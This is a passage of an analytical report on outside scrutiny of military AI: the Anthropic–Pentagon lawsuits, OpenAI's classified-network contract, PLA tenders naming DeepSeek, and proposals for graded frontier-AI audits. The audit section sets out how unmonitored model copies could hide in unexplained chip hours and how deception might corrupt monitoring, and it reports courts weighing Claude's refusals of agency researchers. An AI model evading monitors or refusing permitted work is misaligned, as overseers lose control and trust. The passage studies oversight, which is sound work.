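| First ruling | 26 March: the judge temporarily blocked the designation, Trump's order and Hegseth's ban | 8 April: the judges refused to suspend the designation |
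| Main ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic | 25 September: for the Pentagon, by two votes to one |
| Does the risk have to involve hostile intent? | Yes | No, according to the majority |
| Result | The designation and Hegseth's wider ban on contractors are void | The Pentagon can keep Anthropic's products out of its systems and contracts |

Even the rulings in Anthropic's favour left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier, as Judge Lin (2026) wrote in March. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear its case. The government opposed the request, as Foretek (2026) reported on 18 November in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) used three earlier cases to predict that it would probably grant the request, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case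 Next?*

The lawsuits tested a Pentagon claim, written by Michael, that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it could not reach a model after delivering it, and the government offered nothing to contradict this. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the government abandoned the claim in Washington, but the majority thought it enough that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory push updates. In California, Judge Lin accepted evidence that Claude can't receive updates like ordinary software. Anthropic has to train a replacement model, which the Pentagon tests before using.

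The courts also interpreted the same incidents differently. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the Washington majority relied on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency and that Anthropic had said a potential operation would violate its terms. According to the California court, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had met refusals while using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic had promptly worked to fix the problem. The court also found that the government had not established what an Anthropic executive meant by questioning one operation, and that Amodei had confirmed before the designation that the company did not object to that operation.

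Both readings are defensible because the Washington court asked only whether Hegseth's judgement was reasonable. A general could reasonably worry about a model that sometimes refuses requests, even if the supplier has fixed every past refusal. But the ruling doesn't establish that Claude ever failed the military in an operation.

Judge Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic largely for criticising it in public, but the Washington court rejected the claim of retaliation. If other companies believe Judge Lin's finding, they may keep their disputes with the Pentagon private, and outsiders would lose one of their few sources of information on military contracts.

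The Pentagon has kept its position. Michael said on CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic's terms forbid "battlefield management applications" and "weapons development", according to remarks reproduced in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). This does not match the court's finding that Anthropic had offered to drop all but two restrictions, though he may have been describing its standard terms.

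### OpenAI's excerpts

Late on 27 February Sam Altman announced an agreement to put OpenAI's models on the Pentagon's classified networks. OpenAI published parts of the agreement the next day. It listed three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. But the published contract language began by allowing the Pentagon to use the system "for all lawful purposes", the standard Anthropic had refused.

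Critics soon found gaps. Axios noted that the surveillance clause covered "unconstrained" collection of Americans' private information but did not mention public information. Altman had promised "human responsibility for the use of force", but a commander can be responsible for a weapon that selects its own targets. Bloomberg observed that the promise was close to existing Pentagon policy and stopped short of Anthropic's ban on fully autonomous weapons.

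On 2 March OpenAI announced additions to its agreement. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), it said the new language ruled out domestic surveillance of Americans, including through commercially bought personal data. This partly met what Anthropic had asked for. The following day SiliconANGLE, citing Axios, reported that the parties had not formally signed the revision. The amended contract that The Intercept later described is dated 27 February, before the additions, so it can't show whether the parties signed the revision afterwards. OpenAI told The Intercept that its signed agreement reflects its red lines.

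OpenAI also said the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. According to Poulson, OpenAI's contract with Cyber Command was active at the time. Both statements can be true, because Cyber Command is a military command and not an intelligence agency. But the same officer has led both Cyber Command and the NSA, and few readers would have guessed from the announcement that OpenAI was training Cyber Command's staff.

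### Why an excerpt is not enough

Under one added sentence, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". Readers need the definition of "domestic surveillance" to know what this prohibits. For example, an analyst might want to know whom a foreign official met in Chicago. She gives the model location data bought from a broker, covering thousands of phones, and it produces a list of names, mostly of Americans. She may have complied if the term means deliberately targeting an American, because her target was a foreigner, but she has broken the rule if it includes information about Americans that she could have expected to collect.

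The sentence also begins with "Consistent with applicable laws" and names the Fourth Amendment and two statutes. Tillipman argues that such wording leaves interpretation to the government, which acts first and can defend its reading later. OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies "as they exist today", which would protect it against later changes. Without the full text, outsiders can't tell how that works or who decides what today's law means.

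A company's remedies depend on the type of contract. Under ordinary procurement rules, a company that objects to how the government uses its product must usually keep supplying it and claim money afterwards. Other transaction agreements have only the dispute procedures that the parties wrote into them. If the model reaches the military through another contractor's software, the relevant limits may be in a separate document. OpenAI did not say in its announcement which type of contract it had.

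The red line on autonomous weapons has the same problem. Bloomberg reported that OpenAI's models would translate spoken commands into digital instructions for drone swarms as part of a Pentagon prize competition. OpenAI said this complied with its policies. Whether translating an order counts as "directing" a weapon depends on how "directing" is defined and on what the drones do between orders.

On 1 May the Pentagon announced more agreements for its classified networks. *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026) lists seven companies: OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, NVIDIA, SpaceX and Reflection. Harris and Cho count eight with such agreements by that date. The Pentagon described the permitted purpose as "lawful operational use". That phrase raises the same questions for each company, and outsiders have even less text to examine than they had for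 OpenAI.

### Claude in the war with Iran

The public relies mostly on journalists' unnamed sources to learn how the military used Claude. Even a complete copy of the contract would show only what the military is allowed to do.

The war with Iran began on 28 February, the day after Trump's order. The Intercept recounts a March Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command had used Claude against Iran, including for "target identification". Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that Claude was generating proposed targets through Maven, a military data system built by the contractor Palantir. Both reports came after the ban, but they don't show that anyone defied it, because Trump and Hegseth had allowed six months for the phase-out. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* relays an Al Jazeera report that the military had already used Claude in the January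 operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

Official statements are vaguer. The judges who refused to suspend the designation in April wrote that the department had begun using Claude "in connection with various military operations" in 2024. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) quotes this part of their order. Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* reports that the military confirmed using such tools and said that humans make the final decisions. These statements and the press reports together make it very likely that Claude played some part in the war. They don't show how carefully anyone checked the model's suggestions, because an officer who approves a target after ten seconds still makes the final decision.

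On the first day of the war, an American airstrike killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, according to The Intercept. When Bloomberg News asked Amodei whether the military had used his company's tools in that strike, he said he did not know. Poulson mentions a CNN finding that the strike was at least partly due to outdated Defense Intelligence Agency information, which still listed the school as a military target. Claude might have had no part in the strike, might have suggested the target from the outdated list, or might have summarised files about it without affecting the decision. An investigator would need the logs from Maven and the officers' testimony to find out.

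Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the military still uses Claude. Asked about this on CNBC in November, Michael said, "Not for sort of war activities, not for our supply chain activities", which does not rule out other uses.

### What a company can see on a classified network

Information disclosed in court makes Amodei's answer credible. Anthropic supplies special models called Claude Gov to the Pentagon or one of its contractors, and cannot see users' prompts. Part of the system gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see those either. Judge Lin wrote that the limits on military use were "purely contractual" and that Anthropic could not enforce them technologically.

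Most of this evidence came from Anthropic, and the judge did not inspect the network herself. But the government was trying to show that Anthropic had too much control, so it had good reason to challenge the evidence. The government did not do so, which makes the evidence fairly strong. The evidence that Anthropic could not sabotage Claude was also awkward for the company, because it showed that Anthropic could not tell whether the military respected its two red lines.

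OpenAI claims to have much more control. It says its models run only in the cloud, with safety software it operates, so it can "independently verify" that nobody crosses the red lines. It also says staff with security clearances take part.

| | Anthropic (Claude Gov) | OpenAI (classified networks) |
|---|---|---|
| Basis for the account | Evidence that the government did not dispute in court | The company's own description |
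| Can it see how the military uses the model? | Not directly, and it cannot read prompts or risk scores | It says it can verify compliance, but has not said who sees what |
| Can it stop a request? | Not after delivery, though the model may refuse because of its training | It says it controls the safety software |
| Can it change the system? | Only by supplying a new model, which the Pentagon tests first | It says it can update its classifiers, the programs that flag prohibited requests |

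If OpenAI's description is accurate, its arrangement would be better for verification than Anthropic's. The redacted "System Oversight" section may contain the terms that would confirm or undermine that description. Tillipman also sees an unresolved conflict over whether the contract obliges OpenAI to let through a lawful request that its software blocks. Altman told employees, "You do not get to make operational decisions." He hoped the government would accept the safety software because of the quality of OpenAI's models, even if the software "annoys them".

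A classifier can also analyse only what passes through it. It could flag a request to track a named American, but it could not tell from a list of phone numbers alone whether they belonged to foreign soldiers or to protesters in Ohio. To tell the difference, OpenAI would need to know where the list came from and what legal authority the analyst had. Even if OpenAI's cleared staff recognised a violation, secrecy laws could stop them from telling the public or most of their colleagues. OpenAI might be able to verify that the Pentagon kept its promises, but outsiders would have to rely on OpenAI's account.

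### Who could check use

**Courts** can force the parties to produce evidence, as the Anthropic case showed, but they decide only the disputes brought to them. Neither court in that case had to determine how the military had used Claude. Someone the military watched illegally might not know enough to sue. Judges may also be reluctant to intervene in wartime. When the Washington judges refused to suspend the designation, they contrasted one company's financial losses with "judicial management" of how the military gets AI during a conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

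**Congress** can hold closed hearings and demand classified records. It also has a right to certain notices, but these may contain little detail. Hegseth had to notify congressional committees of Anthropic's designation. By law, he could exclude the company only if less intrusive measures were not reasonably available, but his letters did not describe any that the Pentagon had considered. Poulson reports that Senator Raphael Warnock called for a bipartisan investigation of the strike on the school. Investigators could at least ask whether AI had suggested the target.

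**Inspectors general**, the internal watchdogs of federal departments, are probably best placed to do routine checks. The risk scores that Anthropic cannot read are on government systems, so the Pentagon's inspector general could look up the highest ones and ask what the users were doing. But the law lets the Secretary of Defense stop the inspector general from examining some operational and intelligence matters if he informs Congress.

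Auditors from outside the government with security clearances could do similar work, and might know more about how models fail. The Pentagon and the companies have not announced such an arrangement. An auditor would need the prompts, the model's answers, and each task's purpose and legal basis, because an innocent-looking prompt may serve an illegal purpose.

Any of these bodies would have to review a sample of prompts. The Pentagon says 1.3 million of its personnel used GenAI.mil in its first five months. If each sent ten prompts a week (an invented figure), an auditor reading 1,000 prompts a day would need more than 35 years to read one week's worth. Risk scores from software would help her choose which prompts to read, but she would also need a random sample in case the software gave low scores to the worst uses.

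### The case for secrecy

The Pentagon has good reasons to hide how it uses AI. If Iran knew which data Maven relied on, it could feed the system false information. If an enemy knew which requests a model refuses, it might try to disguise its activity so that the model would refuse to answer questions about it. A public list of the places where OpenAI's engineers work could put them in danger. The companies also have trade secrets to protect.

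The government also argues that elected leaders and their officials should control military operations. When the Washington court sided with the Pentagon in April, the acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, wrote that such authority belonged to the president and the department, "not a tech company", according to MeriTalk. This is a serious argument against letting a supplier veto operations, but a much weaker one for keeping contract terms from the public, because voters can't hold leaders responsible for rules they aren't allowed to read.

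Some of the withheld information also seems unlikely to help an enemy. The Pentagon could define "domestic surveillance" publicly without revealing a target, a method or a unit's location. Since it says it has no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, a clear definition should do it little harm. It let OpenAI publish selected sentences from the contract within a day of the announcement, so it evidently does not consider all the terms secret. It could also publish the definitions those sentences depend on, the type of contract and the procedure for disputes, while keeping the technical annexes classified.

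## Chinese military purchase records as evidence about developers

Chinese AI developers say much less about their military work than American developers, who usually announce theirs, so outsiders have turned to the buyer's records. The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, publishes many of its tenders, which invite companies to bid for a contract, and award notices, which name the winner. Military scientists also file patents and publish papers. AI developers don't write the PLA's notices, so they can't soften the wording. But a notice may mention a developer only because the buyer wanted its model, and the developer may have had no part in the purchase.

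### What researchers have counted

The largest studies come from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) analysed 2,857 AI-related award notices from 2023 and 2024. They searched for a long list of Chinese keywords, then sorted the results twice, once by words in each notice's title and once with an OpenAI language model. A person resolved any disagreements. They counted anything that "may involve" AI, including data collection, and their title keywords included "server" and "drone", so most of these contracts may not have involved a language model.

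The notices named 1,560 winners. Of the 338 that won at least two contracts, nearly three-quarters were companies that report no state ownership. About 2,090 notices gave a price, totaling $535.5 million, or an average of roughly $256,000. McFaul and colleagues warn that the notices exclude classified purchases and do not represent everything the PLA buys. Their dataset is also missing a set of contracts from January to April 2023.

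Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) used the same method in *China's Military AI Wish List* and collected more than 9,000 tenders from the same two years. They used a language model to translate the documents and read a large subset themselves. The PLA wanted AI for almost everything, from finding submarines to making deepfakes, usually on small budgets and often within three to six months. Probasco and colleagues did not count tenders by purpose, because many gave too little detail, and they could not tell whether any of the requests led to a system that the PLA adopted.

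Both datasets end in December 2024, just before DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, became famous for models that anyone can download. For an October 2025 investigation carried by The Jerusalem Post, Reuters reviewed hundreds of papers, patents and purchase records, including later ones. A dozen PLA tenders from 2025 referred to DeepSeek's models, and one mentioned Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. Reuters could not establish whether the PLA's suppliers had built all the products.

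*DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) reported "dozens" of documents over six months that explicitly called for tools based on DeepSeek. Cheung had reviewed several hundred tenders from the PLA's procurement site on behalf of the Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank. The site posts around 25,000 notices a day, so even several dozen would be a tiny share. Reuters saw this work before publication but could not verify all of the tenders.

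Two newer accounts extend the record to 2026. McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* draws on thousands of documents from about three years and describes several that name DeepSeek or Qwen. In November 2026, two committees of the US House of Representatives published a joint report, summarised in IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026). The joint report cites notices that name DeepSeek, Qwen and models from three other Chinese developers (Zhipu, Moonshot AI and MiniMax).

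These counts are hard to add up because one project can produce several notices. McFaul and Bresnick describe a March 2025 notice for a cyber range, a practice ground for hacking, with "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". The House committees cite a 10 July notice with the same two phrases. The PLA may have wanted two cyber ranges, or it may have advertised one twice. The counts could also be too low, because a keyword search misses any product that contains DeepSeek's model under another name.

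### From a tender to the developer

The March notice, from a military unit in Anhui Province, required a system that could "achieve intelligent integration with DeepSeek and other large models". This is good evidence that somebody in the unit wanted the system to work with DeepSeek's models, though the words "and other large models" suggest that DeepSeek may have been named partly as an example. An outsider would need several more kinds of record to support a claim about DeepSeek itself.

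| Claim | Record that would support it | What is public about DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| A military unit wanted the model | A tender that names it | Dozens of tenders |
| A supplier won the contract | An award notice | Awards to companies that build products on DeepSeek's models |
| The supplier delivered a working system | An acceptance report or a final payment | Nothing in these studies |
| Military staff or weapons engineers used it | Logs, or the users' own accounts | An aircraft designer's remarks and some test results in Chinese defence papers |
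| DeepSeek knew about it | Letters, a sales contract or a request for support | Nothing in these studies |
| DeepSeek helped | An invoice from the company, or a version of the model that it never released | Statements by US officials |

A project can fail at any stage, so neither a request nor a contract award proves delivery. The PLA asked for packs of AI-powered robot dogs in November 2024, but Reuters could not find out whether anyone supplied them. Shanxi 100 Trust, a private company, is one of the biggest winners of DeepSeek-related contracts, according to Cheung and Lau. The PLA has suspended it from procurement for a year for submitting falsified bidding documents.

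Most evidence of use comes from people other than the buyers. A senior engineer who had worked on China's J-15 and J-35 fighters said publicly that his team was using DeepSeek. He works for a state-owned aircraft maker, not the PLA, but his remark is better evidence of use than any tender. Cheung and Lau also cite Chinese defence researchers who found that a smaller DeepSeek model sometimes assigned targets too aggressively, and who noted unstable response times and small test samples. These complaints are evidence of use too, because someone presumably tried the model to find the faults, and the researchers had little reason to invent them.

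Claims about performance deserve more suspicion. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University claimed that their DeepSeek-powered system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, and that human planners would need 48 hours. Reuters could not verify this. The claim is also only about speed, so the assessments could all have been poor.

In a footnote, CSET's Probasco and colleagues seem to confuse the company that makes a model with the company that sells a system to the PLA. Many tenders require bidders to have operated for at least three years. The researchers infer that some tenders lack this condition, because the PLA was requesting models from DeepSeek, which began only in 2023. But the condition applies to the bidder, and an older company could have bid with a product that used DeepSeek's model without DeepSeek knowing.

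McFaul and Bresnick also sometimes claim more than their records show. They write that their findings show the PLA is "deploying those models for military use cases", but the documents they describe are requests, and near the end they say the records don't allow comprehensive claims about adoption. Their essay argues for tighter limits on China's access to American computing power, and deployment would support that argument better than requests do. They may still be right about deployment, because it would be surprising if none of so many requests had led to a working system.

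### Why downloadable models weaken the inference

DeepSeek, Alibaba and several other Chinese developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone can copy them and run the model on their own computers. The developer receives no order and sees no prompts. A May 2026 tender that the House committees cite required four families of models to work on an internal military network with no internet connection, where the developers could not observe them.

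The committees' inquiry was mainly about American companies that use Chinese models, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks Posed by PRC* (2026). According to the committees' report, Airbnb told investigators that it ran customised versions of Qwen on computers in the United States for customer support. Airbnb and the delivery company DoorDash both said they had never paid a Chinese model developer or signed a commercial agreement with one. Like Airbnb, a Chinese defence contractor can build a service on Qwen without dealing with Alibaba.

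Baptista (2026), in *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*, reported for Reuters on more than 80 Chinese papers and patents. According to the report, military researchers had used outputs from OpenAI and Anthropic models to train Chinese defence systems. These documents are stronger evidence of use than a tender, because the researchers describe work they say they have done. But few people would conclude that OpenAI and Anthropic chose to help the PLA, and the same caution should apply to DeepSeek.

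Even a model's name can mislead readers about who developed it. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory issued a tender for sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which the US bars from export to China, for research with "DeepSeek-70B" and "Qwen-32B". The first is probably a version of Meta's Llama that DeepSeek trained further. Its mention in the tender does not show that either DeepSeek or Meta was involved in the laboratory's research.

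DeepSeek could still be helping the PLA directly, since a company can publish its weights and also send engineers to help the army install them. An isolated network might make such help more valuable. But the tenders are weak evidence either way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader sees a 30% chance that DeepSeek helps the PLA directly. If it does, there is a 95% chance that the PLA's tenders will name its models. If it doesn't, the chance is still 80%, because the models are good and free. Seeing such tenders should then raise the reader's estimate only to about 34%. Another hundred tenders would add little, since the models' popularity would explain those as well.

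An award notice that named DeepSeek as the contractor would be much stronger evidence. If outsiders had a 40% chance of finding one when DeepSeek was helping the military, and a 2% chance of finding a mistaken or forged one when it wasn't, finding one would raise an analyst's estimate that it was helping from 30% to about 90%. The contracts that the US government released under its freedom of information law are also this stronger kind of evidence, because the developers signed them.

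Records that mention chips support a slightly stronger inference than records that mention models, because somebody must physically supply a chip. The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls* (2026) describes a WireScreen study that traced PLA attempts to buy Nvidia hardware through institutions and commercial firms between 2019 and 2025. Reuters found 35 patent applications in which academics at a PLA university and seven military-linked universities referred to Nvidia's A100 chips, and 15 that cited Huawei's Ascend. If a patent application describes training on an A100, someone probably had access to the chip. But Reuters could not tell whether these chips had entered China before the US banned their export in 2022, and Nvidia said it cannot track individual resales of products it has already sold, so the buyer's records may not show what the manufacturer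 knew.

### What US officials say about DeepSeek

In June 2025 an unnamed senior State Department official made a much stronger allegation to Reuters. According to NDTV's *DeepSeek Aids China's Military And Evaded Export Controls*, which reproduces the Reuters report, the official said DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations, would probably continue to do so, and had gone "above and beyond open-source access" to its models. If that is true, DeepSeek can't defend itself by saying that anyone can download its weights.

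| The official's claim | Published evidence |
|---|---|
| Purchase records of the PLA and affiliated defence organisations mention DeepSeek more than 150 times | Reuters could not verify the number, but the dozens of tenders that other researchers found make it plausible |
| DeepSeek provided technology services to PLA research institutions | None; the Reuters report does not name an institution, a service or a date |
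| Its help went beyond giving access to open models | None |
| It shares user information with China's surveillance apparatus | None for actual sharing, though Chinese law requires companies to hand over data on request |

The only claim with much public support is therefore the least informative about DeepSeek's conduct. In October 2025 a State Department spokesperson repeated the allegation to Reuters almost word for word, saying that DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support. This put the department more openly behind the allegation but added no new evidence for it.

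The US government may have better evidence that it can't publish, such as an intercepted message or an informant's report. The official's allegation is plausible, since Chinese policy encourages civilian companies to work with the military. But the official spoke anonymously during a trade war, when the US government had reasons to present China's best-known AI company as a threat, so outsiders can reasonably regard the allegation as unproven.

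DeepSeek and China's defence ministry did not answer Reuters' questions in October about military uses of DeepSeek's AI. The Chinese foreign and commerce ministries had not responded in June either. DeepSeek's silence is weak evidence that it works with the army, because it would probably stay silent whether or not it did. A firm denial could annoy the Chinese government, and an admission could bring American sanctions.

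In October 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security ordered 102 civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove its software, because of the risk that sensitive data would reach China. ChinaTechNews' *Beijing Hits Back After U.S. Orders Federal Agencies to Ban Chinese AI* (2026) reported that Mao Ning, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, accused Washington of overstretching the idea of national security. She was responding to the ban, so her remarks neither confirm nor deny that DeepSeek helps the military.

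The House committees' report includes an allegation of direct contact between the military and a developer, Zhipu. People associated with a PLA cyber intelligence unit reportedly visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August. The committees had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the unit and the company. A visit is more direct evidence about a developer than a tender is, because the developer's staff would normally know who had come to see them. But the committees didn't report what the visitors discussed. They might have wanted custom work, a product demonstration, or help with a model they had already downloaded. The committees also found an October 2024 tender for Zhipu's models on a military office network. Together, the tender and the visits make a working relationship more likely than either would alone, but they don't show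 that the visits were about that network.

### Records that outsiders can no longer open

Probasco and colleagues write that the tenders they studied are "no longer accessible online". They don't explain why. The PLA may have removed them deliberately or let old pages expire. Access has narrowed, but the House committees were still able to cite notices from 2026.

CSET also left out citations to individual tenders because the documents are sensitive, but it invited readers to send questions. A reader who wants to check a translation, or find out whether a tender specified DeepSeek or only mentioned it as an example, has to ask CSET. Although the PLA published the records, most outsiders now have to trust the researchers who saved copies.

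The PLA also chooses what to publish. It probably posts detailed tenders to attract companies that have never worked with it, as Probasco and colleagues suggest, and it can keep its most sensitive purchases off the public site. If foreign researchers' findings persuade it to publish less, the number of tenders naming DeepSeek could fall while the PLA's use of the model grows. If researchers kept dated copies of the tenders in a shared archive, other teams could at least recheck the existing counts and notice when the PLA stopped publishing a certain kind of tender.

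## Proposals for independent audits, and the laws and pledges behind them

Anthropic and OpenAI choose which evaluators to admit and how much to show them. A system of independent audits would take some of those choices away from developers. The most detailed proposal is *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, January 2026), which distinguishes audits from verification and evaluation.

Proposals for independent audits date back to at least April 2020, when Miles Brundage, then at OpenAI, and dozens of co-authors published *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, a report on how developers could make claims that other people can check. They wanted auditors to have "privileged and secured access" to private information so that they could judge whether a company's statements about safety, security, privacy and fairness were accurate. OpenAI put auditing first in its list of the report's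 ten mechanisms, with a call for a task force on how to conduct and pay for audits. In 2026, Brundage and colleagues still treat how to pay for audits as an unsolved problem.

### What an audit would add to publication

Brundage and colleagues would like companies to publish more, but they argue that even an honest company could not earn justified trust by doing so. Some details have to stay confidential, and many others mean little to non-experts. Brundage and colleagues also expect public products to reveal less over time. For example, when several models work on a problem together, the final answer shows little about how they reached it. As a warning from another industry, the paper cites the Boeing 737 MAX disasters as an example of excessive self-certification.

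An audit would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft or tampering, and harms that arise from people's interactions with AI, such as emotional dependence. For each, the auditor would check the company's claims and compare its conduct with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The auditor would examine the company's models, computing hardware and decision-making to avoid abstraction errors, in which a correct finding about one part misleads people about the whole company. Hardware matters because a company that can't account for how its chips were used may not know about all of its training runs, or may be hiding one.

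### Four levels of assurance

Some audits can go deeper than others, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show readers how much the auditor saw and how much she had to assume.

| Level | Duration | Access | What the auditor takes on trust | What could still be hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; some internal documents; a few interviews | Most of what the company tells her | Abilities that take skill to bring out, gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed systems |
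| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Deeper access to the main systems; samples of logs; computing records; past incidents; staff in several departments | That the samples are typical and nobody is actively deceiving her | Problems outside the samples, secret training runs, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Everything by default, including model weights, training data and internal messages about safety | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Deception that corrupts the monitoring, collusion between several parties, doctored hardware |
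| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this plus tamper-evident records, surprise inspections and several independent teams | Very little, such as the soundness of well-studied cryptography | Entirely new methods of evasion, unknown flaws in that cryptography |

The largest step is from AAL-2 to AAL-3. Up to AAL-2, the auditor looks mainly for mistakes and carelessness. She may catch a company that reported only its best test results, but she would probably not discover a model that everyone at the company had agreed not to mention. From AAL-3 upwards, she treats deception as a possibility. According to the paper, countries might need AAL-4 to check an agreement between the United States and China.

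They recommend that developers within about a year of the state of the art meet at least AAL-1, and that the leading developers reach AAL-2 soon. They estimate, with great uncertainty, that AAL-1 would cost $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 $1 million or more, and higher levels several million dollars a year.

In January, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-2 audits could be ready by mid-2026, and AAL-3 possibly by early 2027 if heavy investment began soon. This timeline looks optimistic. METR's eleven-week study of Anthropic's research speed resembles AAL-2, but it covered only one question, and METR had no access to the unreleased models.

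### One claim at each level

Suppose a developer says that a monitor runs on all internal use of its newest model. The hard word to check is "all".

At AAL-1, the auditor reads a description of the monitor and asks the engineers how it works. She can stage some bad behaviour and see whether the monitor flags it. She can then report that the monitor exists and catches certain things, but she has only the company's statement to support the word "all".

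At AAL-2, an auditor can draw sessions at random from the company's logs and check that the monitor recorded each one. If one session in 500 ran without the monitor, a sample of 300 would miss every such session about 55% of the time, and a sample of 1,500 about 5% of the time. A larger sample doesn't help if the system that bypasses the monitor also bypasses the log. Interviews might help, because a researcher may mention an old test cluster that nobody ever connected to either one.

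At AAL-3, she can compare the logs with the work the chips did. Say the company has 100,000 chips running all month, and she can match 99% of their working hours to known jobs. The unexplained 1% equals 1,000 chips running day and night. That is too few for a major training run, but enough for 125 unmonitored copies of a model that needs eight chips per copy. The company would still have to keep any mention of those copies out of its internal messages, and everyone who used them would have to stay silent.

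AAL-4 is meant to close this gap with surprise inspections, rewards for whistleblowers, and chips that sign records of the software they run. The technical part depends on methods that do not yet work at this scale.

Even a complete answer would show only that the monitor ran, not that it can notice anything important. The difference between "some" and "all" also matters in practice. Before the attack on Hugging Face, which began in research workloads, an auditor who tested only OpenAI's monitoring of internal coding could have written a favourable and entirely accurate report.

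### The developers' narrower view

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) gives outsiders a smaller role. The Forum is an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Its report describes practices that member companies use or are considering.

The Forum's report describes three things outsiders can do for a developer. They can confirm its work by repeating tests or examining its reasoning, such as by checking whether a quiz about pathogens measures the ability to make a weapon or only knowledge of microbiology. They can test the model with their own methods. They can also provide expertise the company lacks. The developer decides when outside assessment would be useful and gives assessors "only the minimum information necessary". The report excludes broader auditing and checks of legal compliance.

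Keeping access to a minimum makes sense because an assessor can't leak a secret it never receives. But somebody has to decide what access is necessary before the assessor has seen the material, and in practice that will be the developer. The Forum concedes that documents show how a company meant its safeguards to work, which may differ from how they do work, and this is why the claim about the monitor is hard to verify.

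The two papers also disagree about who counts as an outsider. The Forum would let sufficiently independent employees carry out some of the open-ended testing. Brundage and colleagues reject this because they don't think a company's internal auditors are independent enough to reassure anyone else.

### Objections to audits, and the remedies on offer

An auditor needs a standard to audit against, and the existing ones lack detail. Most laws require a developer to have a safety policy but specify little about its contents, so a company could pass an audit by faithfully following a weak policy. Brundage and colleagues want a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that has overseen American financial auditors since the Enron scandal. The government would approve its standards, and the body would accredit auditors, inspect their work and expel the bad ones. It could test the standards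 by having a second team repeat an audit with the same access. If two competent teams drew opposite conclusions from the same files, that would show the standard was too vague to support either. But no such body can settle how much danger the public should accept. Brundage and colleagues mention a proposal that governments set that limit and leave private bodies to find ways of meeting it.

Companies worry more about leaks. An auditor who moves between rivals could take secrets with her, or a spy could steal them from her. The proposed precautions are already used in company mergers and include background checks, on-site work, locked-down devices and legal penalties. Software can also let an auditor run a test without seeing everything behind it. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use. Another precaution is to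 divide the secrets among several auditors. But the more finely a company divides the information, the less likely anyone is to see how the parts fit together, a drawback that gets little discussion in the proposals. A lead auditor can reduce this problem only if she sees most of the information herself.

Paying auditors without compromising their independence is harder. In financial auditing, the usual warning sign is a client that supplies more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. An AI auditor with six equally large clients would get about 17% from each, and there are not many more leading developers than that. Brundage and colleagues consider drawing the money instead from insurers, a fund administered by a regulator, business customers, or a levy on the whole industry. To take invented figures, a 0.1% levy on combined developer revenue of $50 billion would raise $50 million a year, enough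 for up to 50 audits at the lowest price for AAL-2.

Insurers have a financial reason to want accurate audits, since they pay when something goes wrong. But some are already excluding AI-related harm from their policies, and no insurer could cover the worst catastrophes in full. A pooled fund looks more promising if the regulator also chooses the auditor, because companies could otherwise choose a lenient one. The paper endorses none of these models, because there is little evidence about how well they work.

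A shortage of qualified people may limit audits more than money does. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety assessments of frontier AI at the end of 2025. If each of ten developers needed a permanent team of 20 for an AAL-3 audit, that would take 200 people, perhaps most of the field. Brundage and colleagues propose formal qualifications, extra training for academics, and partnerships between specialist groups and large professional firms. These would help, but training takes time, and large firms often have other business with developers.

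The people who know a developer's systems best tend to be its former employees, who may also own its shares. The authors would bar anyone with a direct stake in the company from leading its audit, and suggest that recent employees work on narrow technical tasks under someone else. This seems a sensible compromise while experts are so scarce.

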